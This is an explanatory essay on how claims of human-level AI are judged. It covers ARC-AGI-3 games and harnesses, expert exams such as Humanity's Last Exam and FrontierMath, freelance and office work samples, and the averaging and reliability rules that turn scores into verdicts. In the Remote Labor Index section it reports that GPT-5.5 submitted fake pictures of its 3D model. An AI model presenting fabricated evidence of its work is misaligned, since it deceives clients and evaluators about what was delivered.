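Matching the median on every faculty is also harder than it sounds. By definition, about half of people reach the median on any one faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, the proportion reaching it on all ten would be

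(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

or about one adult in a thousand. In reality people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the true figure is higher, but it must still be well below half. Most people would therefore fail this test of ordinary ability, just as they would fail the prize-calibre tasks. The difference is one of degree. A person who falls short on attention or memory usually falls a little short, while GPT-5's score for storing new memories was zero. A defender of the median rule could reasonably allow AI the sort of small weaknesses that people have, but then someone has to decide how small.

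### Games without instructions

ARC Prize bases its tests on a definition of intelligence rather than a list of abilities. The tests come from François Chollet, an AI researcher who argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. Measuring that requires tasks that are new to everyone.

In the first two versions of his benchmark, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of grids made of coloured cells. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic concepts that people have at birth or acquire very early with little teaching. They contain no English, for instance, because a person or machine that had already learned it would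 have an unfair advantage.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions, so they have to experiment to learn what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. Each new level combines the same mechanics into a harder problem. *Schema* (2026), a paper on AI agents that learn unfamiliar environments, reports that there are 135 games. The public can play 25 of them. ARC Prize keeps 55 "semi-private" games for its own tests of AI models and another 55 for competitions, so that developers can't practise on them.

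To establish a human baseline, the organisers tested 486 members of the public from diverse backgrounds who were not selected for skill at puzzles. *VISTA* (2026), another paper on agents for these games, describes the conditions. People played in 90-minute sessions, with a suggested limit of 20 minutes per game and a firm limit of 30. ARC Prize paid them $115 per session and $5 for each game they completed.

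The organisers counted every action a player took, whether to explore or to carry out a plan. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed it. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report, explains, the score on a completed level depends on the square of the AI's efficiency relative to that baseline. If *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of actions the AI took, then

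level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 115%

If an AI takes 100 actions to complete a level with a baseline of 50, it scores 25%, not 50%. It scores zero on any level it doesn't complete. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all the games.

This standard is also somewhat higher than it looks. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games, but the baseline for each level leaves out everyone who failed to complete it. A player who completes every level with 40% more actions than the baseline would score only about 51%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure because its own model was then below it, but the scoring rule makes such a figure plausible. A score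 of 100% therefore requires completing every level as efficiently as the median successful player, which few of the 486 are likely to have done.

### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

At first, AI models could hardly play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, two of the best models in spring 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model during a test, which determines what the model can remember, see and use.

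ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both arrangements. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets the model write notes and carry them forward but discards the rest of its reasoning between requests. The provider's harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the record of a game grows too long, this harness shortens it by summarising what has happened so far, a process called "compaction".

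OpenAI had complained about this in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol was doing badly. The official harness at that time deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from only a list of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

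ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness. The score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness but never fell below 96.7% in the provider's harness, even with reasoning effort set to "none". The model could evidently work out the games, but in the standard harness its score also depended on whether it wrote down what it would need later. More effort seems to have helped with that. The model wrote its notes in a dense shorthand it made up for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".

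The comparison with people comes only from the provider's harness, where GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI learned to complete the games, but it now says they haven't. However, the AI was much more expensive. Its best run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game if it played all 55 semi-private games once, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

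Which score should count depends on the comparison. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it treats all companies alike and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. For comparing AI with people, the provider's harness seems fairer. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and someone who lost every thought after each move would play very badly. Burnell and colleagues' rule that people and AI should work under the same conditions also supports using the provider's harness. Even 62.7% is probably above the average tester's score, although OpenAI's estimate of 48% for that score comes from different games.

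Too much help can make it unfair to compare a model's results with people's. In a third arrangement, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own programs, and for one maze game it built separate tools for navigation, combat and tracking the guards. ARC Prize doesn't compare those results with the human ones because its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad. Chollet told The Decoder that letting companies use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but that he could accept it if they reported the settings and the cost clearly.

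Newer models have done better still. The competition results that ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026, as reported by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, include the first perfect score:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

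AI scores on one test rose from under 1% to 100% in about nine months. The test can no longer distinguish between the best systems when they run in the provider's harness, though it still can when they run in the standard one.

### From closed tests to open-ended work

ARC Prize does not call GPT-6 Astra AGI. It had already said, when it launched ARC-AGI-3, that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games in ARC-AGI-3 cover a narrow part of that. In these games, the same action always gets the same response, and each game has a definite goal. Much of what people do has neither property. A parent deciding how to help a child who hates school has to decide what would count as success, and may not find out for years whether the decision was right.

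The battery has the same weakness. One of its planning items is a 14-day trip to London, Bucharest and Reykjavik, with a set number of days in each city, a friend to meet in Bucharest towards the end, and direct flights only between certain pairs of cities. The only valid order is Reykjavik, London, Bucharest. GPT-5 got full marks for planning, but Jack Morris's joke about the weekend in Boston concerns another kind of planning, in which the traveller hasn't stated all the constraints and may change their mind. Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim to cover this, and they say that their score measures cognitive abilities and does not directly predict automation.

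Davis's objection to testing machines with human examinations also applies here, and including common-sense questions in the battery only partly addresses it. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes which abilities tend to go together in people. Nobody has shown that the same ten categories are the right way to divide up a machine's abilities, or that a machine with all ten abilities can combine them over several weeks of work.

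The ARC competitions give a more specific reason for caution, since much of a high score can come from engineering for the format. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a system built on a freely available Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and compressed to run without internet access on a single graphics card. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 in a nine-hour run. Its agents tested guesses about each game in short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. Frieder attributes the result to many such choices working together rather than to any single one.

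Frieder did not train the system on the test games, so it did have to learn each one as it played, which a lookup table could not have done. But a person designed its routine of guessing, testing and taking notes for games of this type, so by ARC Prize's own reasoning, part of the score measures the developer's cleverness. On the older ARC-AGI-2, the winning entry in the 2025 contest scored only 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A model with 76 million parameters, almost certainly too small to be useful for much else, has now reached about 36% on that benchmark's public leaderboard.

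There is some evidence on the other side. ARC Prize points out that AI has also proved famous open results in mathematics in 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis, and that this work draws on the same abilities as the games: finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring. If so, success at the games was a sign of something much broader. But mathematics resembles the games in one important way, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. ARC Prize describes the achievement as working exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them, so it is weaker evidence about work in which nobody can write down the goal.

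Failure at the games also showed little about what AI could do elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, when it scored 7.8% in the official harness. Treating that score as a measure of general ability would have badly underestimated the model, and most of the people who beat it at the games could not have understood the conjecture. This is a reason not to rely on an ordinary-ability test alone, at least when forecasting what AI will do. Such a test may still be the right way to decide whether an AI counts as "general", since we would find it very odd if a mathematician could not learn a simple game.

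ARC Prize plans to launch a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will concentrate on the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones. This will be hard to reconcile with the principle of testing what people find easy. Ordinary people do invent things, such as a game to keep children quiet on a train, and a test of such small inventions could keep its baseline of ordinary people. But someone would have to judge whether each invention was any good, which the organisers never had to do when they were counting moves. If they instead want ideas that are new to the world, most of their human testers will fail, and the test will again compare AI with exceptional people.

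## The case for expert exams and paid work

The most direct way to test the claim that AI matches human experts is to give it expert work. People who take this view would leave out ordinary tasks, such as following a film, because the claim doesn't cover them. Clients don't choose an architect by how well she understands comedies, and a system that designed sound buildings but couldn't follow a comedy would still be a good architect. Including the comedy in the test could lead us to reject a true claim.

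Testing AI on paid work also addresses Davis's point that exams for people leave out the abilities everyone shares. To deliver a floor plan, a freelancer has to read the brief, open the client's sketches, keep track of what they show, and notice if the finished drawing is missing a room. A test made from real jobs therefore includes whatever ordinary abilities those jobs require, without anyone having to list them. Exams test these abilities much less well, since an exam question usually supplies everything relevant and asks for one short answer.

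Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) argue in *GDPval* that testing AI on professionals' own tasks could show what it can do before employers adopt it. Figures on how many companies use AI, or how much it adds to economic output, arrive late because new technologies take time to spread, as electricity did over decades.

### Two exams written by experts

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, created it because leading models were already scoring above 90% on older academic tests. Phan, Gatti and colleagues said in the first version of their paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), that they had designed it to be the "final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The version published in Nature, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*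 (2026), drops the word "final".

Nearly 1,000 people, mostly professors, researchers and graduate degree holders, contributed questions. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and offered co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models. A question was rejected if the models answered it correctly, or, if it was multiple-choice, unless the models did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped to improve the questions, and the organisers and expert reviewers picked the final set. They kept some questions private to detect models that do well only on the public ones.

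One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks for a translation of the Palmyrene script on a Roman tombstone. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. About three-quarters of the questions require an exact answer and the rest are multiple-choice. The organisers banned open-ended questions so that a program could do the marking. An AI model compares each answer with the key and accepts equivalent forms, such as a decimal for a fraction.

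The filter makes the scores hard to interpret. The organisers removed every expert question that the models of 2024 could reliably answer, so the low scores at launch were partly by design and don't show how far AI was from expert level. For the same reason, a score of 57% today doesn't mean that a model knows 57% of what experts know. The published results include no scores for people. The human comparison is the contributor who wrote the answer key, a different specialist for each subject, and no single person could come close to full marks.

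The filter also lets through questions with wrong answer keys. If a contributor makes a mistake and the models answer correctly, the models are marked wrong and the question passes. Suppose that 4% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key. Nearly all of those 2,800 would pass, and they would make up more than a fifth of the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers. The reviewers would then have to spot the mistakes, often in a very narrow field.

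This seems to have happened to some extent. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI for science, estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. The exam's organisers followed up with experts and estimated about 18% for a similar set. Those subjects make up less than a fifth of the exam, so errors at either rate would lower a perfect model's overall score by only about 3 to 5 points, unless other subjects have the same problem.

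When Humanity's Last Exam launched, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%. GPT-5 later reached 25.3%. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) puts the best score by early 2026 at about 38%, and the AGI Society gives 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra with tools in September. Small differences between these figures mean little, because sources report different scores for the same model. For Claude Fable 5, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* reports 55.5%, while Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* quotes 59.0% from Anthropic's own table. Zoom also complains, in *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, that people often mix scores for the full exam with scores for the text-only part.

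The exam did test one of the ordinary abilities on Davis's list, knowing when to say "I don't know". Most people would know, for example, that they can't read Palmyrene. The organisers asked each model to rate its confidence in each answer. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it rates at 80% confidence, but GPT-4o's ratings were typically out by about 89 percentage points and GPT-5's by about 50.

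### FrontierMath

FrontierMath covers only mathematics and has no multiple-choice questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, launched it in late 2024 with funding from OpenAI. More than 70 mathematicians wrote the problems, all new and unpublished (*Thinking Machines*, 2025). Tiers 1 to 3 run from advanced undergraduate to beginning graduate level. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who helped write Tier 4, describes that tier's problems as ones a professional might work on or hand to an advanced postdoctoral researcher.

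However abstract the problem, the answer must be a single exact number, with at least about 20 digits by that mathematician's account. A program can check such a number instantly, and nobody is likely to guess it. This is why the benchmark could grow to hundreds of problems. First Proof, which asks for full proofs, works with batches of ten because people have to check each proof. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch completed Tiers 1 to 3 with 300 problems in February 2025 and added 50 problems in Tier 4 that June. The site also lists a revised version of 338 problems from June 2026.

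The best models solved about 2% of the problems at launch. Scores on Tier 4 then rose quickly. GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on the revised tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September.

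OpenAI's funding raised the worry that its models might have trained on the benchmark's problems. Before the 2026 revision, the company had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch was using, along with their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. Models trained on the 28 should have done better on them, but GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the other 20 (50%). Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* found the same pattern for GPT-5.4 Pro, at 25% and 55%. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI had access to, 52% against 42%, but Epoch did not find any of the differences for that model statistically significant. These results are fairly good evidence that the two models did not cheat.

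A bigger limitation is that the program checks only the number. Models are allowed to search the web, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved one previously unsolved problem apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues more generally that correct answers don't establish sound reasoning, citing early work in which models often reached the right answer by faulty steps. That objection is weaker for 20-digit answers than for multiple-choice ones, and AI has since proved famous theorems outright. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also reported faults in two of the benchmark's 48 problems, one of them in the marking program.

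### Work that clients paid for

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), also from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on complete freelance projects. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace. On average, the freelancers had done 89 jobs there and worked more than 2,300 hours. They sold the researchers past projects for about $41 each, and other professionals online supplied some more. After checking the projects, the researchers kept 240, including animations, architectural plans, video games and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The largest had taken over 100 hours and cost more than $10,000.

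An AI agent gets the client's brief and the input files. Human judges, some of them specialists in the subject, then see the brief, the files, the AI's work and the professional's. They decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version and whether it meets the brief as well as the professional's does. The professional's version serves as the reference, so the comparison isn't blind. Three judges assess each project and the majority decides. The "automation rate" is the percentage of projects the AI passes.

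Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring with a detailed checklist for each project, but a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. They preferred an overall judgment, and they report that judges agreed 94.4% of the time. That figure is less impressive than it sounds. If two judges each passed 2.5% of projects at random, they would agree on

0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 95%

of them, simply because they would both reject nearly everything. The judges may have been very good, since many early failures were obvious, but the agreement rate can't show it. They also took only 11.4 minutes on average. That is long enough to find a corrupted file, but it may be too short as the work improves and the flaws become harder to see.

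In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and GPT-5 had 1.7%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the July 2026 update, gives 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, up from an earlier record of 4.17%. Part of that rise came from a new harness, which added a second agent to inspect the work as a demanding client would and send it back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, three times the limit for other models. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

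The July update also tested whether AI could replace the human judges. Automated judges calibrated on older models overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of its 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model.

Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% is a little under half the human level only because the professional passes by definition. The index doesn't measure how often a second freelancer, given the same brief, would match the first. If that happened 70% of the time, Fable 5.2 would be much closer to an ordinary freelancer than its score suggests.

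### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval covers more conventional office work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and completed them to provide the human versions. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour. Judges might still have recognised some models, because OpenAI's often used em dashes and Grok's work occasionally included its name.

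Claude Opus 4.1 did best when GDPval launched, with judges rating 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the professional's. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, although it had passed only 1.7% of the freelance projects. The two tests appeared within weeks of each other, so the difference must come from the work and how people judged it. GDPval tasks took professionals about seven hours on average, against 29 for the freelance projects, and models did best on tasks under two hours. The freelance projects also included much more design, audio and video.

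More recent GDPval scores are hard to compare with human performance. Labellerr quotes 1932 for Claude Fable 5 and 1769 for GPT-5.5 on GDPval-AA, a version that rates models against one another. These ratings show which model is ahead, but not how often either matches a professional.

A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. When other professionals reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker. They called about 29% of it bad or worse, and about 3% catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Occasional errors that serious, such as an accountant recommending fraud, would drive away a professional's clients even if the rest of the work was excellent.

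Some critics want benchmarks to focus even more on expert work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that GDPval is wrong to choose occupations by their share of the economy, because expensive models will matter most in a few fields. Their benchmark covers chip design, cybersecurity and nine other fields, and deliberately omits government and real estate. This makes sense for tracking the most valuable uses of AI, but is worse for testing a claim about experts in general, many of whom work in government or real estate.

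### The gap between exams and work

GPT-6 Astra has taken both kinds of test and played the ARC-AGI-3 games. The table also includes Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a set of 50 professional tax assignments. To pass an assignment, an attempt must meet 95% of its marking scheme.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 games (provider's harness) | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% |
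| Remote Labor Index | about 21% |
| DAYJOB tax assignments | 4.8% |

The scores are on different scales, and the strict pass mark probably explains part of the low tax result. Surge AI also sells data to AI developers, so it has an interest in showing that models still need training. But the results are still a serious problem for anyone relying on exams. A model that had solved almost all the research-level mathematics problems it was given failed about four in five freelance projects, most of which need no advanced mathematics.

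The exams leave out most of what an expert does before and after answering a question. In FrontierMath, someone else has chosen the problem, stated it exactly and made sure it has a solution. According to the Nature paper on Humanity's Last Exam, high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but would not by itself suggest autonomous research ability or AGI.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked it by the standards expected of people. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models and found that none met the standard for an employee. Epoch couldn't yet hand its own work to models that had nearly finished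 FrontierMath, a benchmark it wrote. Hong and colleagues suggest that developers sometimes train models for benchmarks, much as schools coach students for the SAT.

The failures on the Remote Labor Index in 2025 suggest that adding ordinary tasks to the exams would have revealed some of the gap. Mazeika and colleagues found that 35.7% of the AI's submissions were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. In other projects, a house changed its appearance from one view to the next. People can notice these mistakes without training in animation or architecture. The researchers linked many of the failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when checking required looking or listening. Hendrycks and colleagues had found the same weakness in GPT-5's visual processing with their tests of ordinary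 abilities.

However, GPT-6 Astra's results show that the choice of ordinary tasks matters a great deal. It plays unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people, but that success did not predict how it would do on freelance work. The film and novel tasks on Marcus and Brundage's list might not have predicted this either, since understanding a film is quite different from making a video that a client will accept.

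Other failures depend on professional standards. No ordinary task would expose them, so the only good test is the professional work itself. Some of the AI's web games worked but had graphics that no client would pay for. The tax assignments require an agent to find problems that the client has overlooked, which most adults couldn't do either.

Ordinary abilities matter more in the work that both work-sample tests exclude. The Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring, team projects and anything that requires talking to the client. GDPval's requests include the full context, whereas employees often have to find out what their boss wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 had to work out where the data was and what format to use, and it did worse. Most adults can ask a client what she meant, and a system that couldn't would be a poor replacement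 for a professional however well it did on GDPval.

A separate test could measure whether an AI asks good questions, but putting the client back into the work sample would probably be better. A freelancer has to know which questions are worth a busy client's time, and that depends on the project. If the claim is only that AI can do experts' jobs, a sufficiently realistic work sample makes most separate tests of ordinary tasks unnecessary. A claim of general intelligence is harder to test this way. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, and Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at work the index leaves out.

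## How results become a verdict

Evaluators need a scoring rule to decide whether an AI system's results on a set of tasks match expert performance. The same results can pass under one rule and fail under another.

### Counting passes

Under a threshold rule, AI succeeds if it passes a set number of tasks. Marcus and Brundage set their threshold at eight out of ten and gave every task the same weight, so it doesn't matter which two the AI fails. An AI that does only the six ordinary and expert tasks falls short. But if an AI does everything except follow a film and learn a new video game, it passes eight tasks and Brundage wins the bet.

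The rule in Marcus's 2022 letter to Musk was more lenient. Musk needed AI to manage only three of the five tasks, so he could have won without any expert work if it had managed the film, the novel and the unfamiliar kitchen. He could also have won without a robot if AI had managed the film, the novel and the 10,000 lines of code.

Some made-up probabilities show how much the exceptional tasks matter in the later bet. Suppose AI has a 95% chance of passing each of the six ordinary and expert tasks, a 40% chance of passing each exceptional one, and that no result affects any other. It can reach eight in these ways:

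| Ordinary and expert tasks passed | Chance | Exceptional tasks needed | Chance | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.5% | at least 2 | 52.5% | 38.6% |
| 5 | 23.2% | at least 3 | 17.9% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 3.1% | all 4 | 2.6% | 0.1% |

The last column adds up to about 43%, so Brundage would be more likely to lose than win, even though AI was very likely to do each of the six easier tasks. He needs a 91% chance of winning to break even, which would require AI to have about a 79% chance on each exceptional task.

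The results would not be independent, since an AI that can write a great book can probably also write a great screenplay. That makes little difference in this example. If AI would either pass all four exceptional tasks or fail all four, the chance of reaching eight is about 40%. It makes more difference when AI is unlikely to pass the exceptional tasks. With a 10% chance of passing each one, AI reaches eight about 4% of the time if the results are independent and about 10% of the time if it passes or fails all four together.

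A rule that fits the argument for mixed sets more closely would require all six of the easier tasks and any two of the exceptional ones. In the first example, this would lower the chance of success only from 43% to 39%. It would also fail an AI that could write a prize-calibre novel but couldn't answer questions about someone else's novel.

### Averages and weak spots

An averaged score uses more of the information, because a near miss counts for more than a complete failure. It also requires deciding how far a strength should make up for a weakness, because some averages allow this more than others.

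The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, the sum of the scores divided by how many there are. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product. Their harmonic mean is ten divided by the sum of their reciprocals (one divided by each score). The first row below shows a system that scores 90% on nine abilities and 10% on the other, and the other rows show two ways of improving it.

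| Scores | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 90%, one at 10% | 82% | 72% | 50% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| Nine at 90%, one at 20% | 83% | 77% | 67% |

The arithmetic mean rises a lot when the nine strong abilities are perfected and hardly at all when the weak one is doubled. It suits someone who thinks of generality as a total amount of ability, or an employer who can give the weak part of the job to somebody else. The harmonic mean rises more when the weak ability is doubled, which suits someone who thinks a system is only about as general as its weakest ability allows. The geometric mean is a compromise in which doubling any one score has the same effect on the result, whether it rises from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%.

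The equal-weight AGI Score of Hendrycks, Song and their colleagues is an arithmetic mean. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that such a score can make a system look general when it completely lacks an essential ability. He argues that people's abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, and that a complex system is often limited by its weakest part. His alternative uses a formula that includes all the averages above. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ,

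mean = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean. At still lower values the result approaches the lowest single score. Fourati considers the lowest score impractical as a measure, since nothing would change it except progress on one ability. He therefore averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, and this is what happens to the two models in the original paper:

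| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5's score falls from more than half of the way to AGI to about a quarter, even though its answers are the same. Most of the fall comes from its zero for storing long-term memories. Fourati also considers a hypothetical model that scores 30% on that ability and is otherwise the same as GPT-5. With the ability scores given earlier, the arithmetic mean would rise only from 57% to 60%, but the harmonic mean would rise from 0% to 49%.

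Fourati is right that an average can hide a serious gap, but his own number depends heavily on how he handles zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero however good the other scores are, so he replaces each zero with one part in a million. If he had used 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 39% rather than 16%, although no practical test of memory could distinguish a score of 1% from one part in a million.

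The result also depends on how finely researchers divide the abilities, because if they divide them finely enough, they will find a score of zero in almost any system. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, which combines five skills, but zero for one of the five. Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean of the five scores would be 19%, and an unweighted one 5%.

Fourati points out that 24% is close to the 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2, the grid puzzles described earlier. This is weak support, because a different choice of test could have matched the arithmetic mean. A harmonic mean would also give a zero to people with severe amnesia who can't form new long-term memories, even if they can still hold a conversation and reason well. Few of us would say they had no general intelligence. Fourati could reply, correctly, that they need a lot of help to live and work, but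 that is a reason to report the gap rather than let it reduce the whole score to zero.

Average scores also depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. *AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rates test cases and test-takers on one scale, much as chess organisations rate players, and uses the ratings to predict how likely each test-taker is to succeed at each case. In one example, on planning a vehicle's route through traffic, the best AI is predicted to succeed at an easy case 99.4% of the time and a human expert 99.9%. At a very hard case, the figures are 17% and 47%. If nine-tenths of a test were like the easy case and one-tenth like the hard one, the AI would score 91% and the expert 95%. These similar averages would obscure the 30-point gap on the hard cases, which are the most likely to cause an accident.

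### Doing it once and doing it every time

The bet is about whether AI "can perform" each task, so a lucky legal brief could count as success, which one reader complained about. A system that writes a good brief one time in ten has an 88% chance of producing at least one in 20 attempts, but a client who gets only one brief would be foolish to rely on it.

The bettors, Marcus and Brundage, have settled how to judge whether AI can convert published proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, he and Ernest Davis worked out a clarification, which the bettors added to their post. The judges would choose 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and AI must convert all 20 to pass. The papers could rely only on theorems and definitions that are in existing formal libraries or can be traced back to them by reading a limited number of extra pages.

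This makes the choice of papers easier on AI, but the pass mark is strict. If a system converts each proof correctly with probability *r*, it gets all 20 right with probability *r*²⁰:

| Success rate on each proof | Chance of 20 out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 90% |

A system that most mathematicians would be delighted to use could easily fail. Even a perfect system could fail, because published proofs sometimes contain mistakes. If one published proof in fifty had an error that nobody could repair, a third of all tests would include at least one such proof. The judges have the final say, so they could presumably replace a faulty paper.

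A pass would also be weaker evidence than it seems. A system that is right only 86% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 20 out of 20, so a pass can't reliably rule out a failure rate of one in seven. Showing with 95% confidence that a system is right at least 99% of the time would take about 300 proofs without a failure. Repeated tries would weaken the evidence further. If a system that is right 95% of the time could take the whole test three times, with new papers each time, its chance of passing at least once would rise from 36% to 74%.

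The bet has no such number for the other nine tasks, but some are worded just as strictly. If each line of a 10,000-line program has a 99.99% chance of being correct, the whole program has only a 37% chance of being free of bugs.

How consistently an AI must succeed depends on the task. One Nobel-calibre discovery in a thousand attempts would be extraordinary, as long as scientists could tell which result was the good one. Even laureates aren't expected to make a great discovery on every attempt. Legal briefs have to be good much more consistently. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, a post about trends in AI's ability to do long tasks, said more generally that reliability matters most when failure has serious consequences and when users would find it hard to check the result.

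### How long a task can AI do?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports results at more than one level of reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the "50% time horizon", which is the length of task an AI model can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes human experts, not how long the AI works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

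METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each AI model then attempts every task several times. Researchers fit a curve to the results, in which

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a low β will fail occasionally even on tasks much shorter than its horizon.

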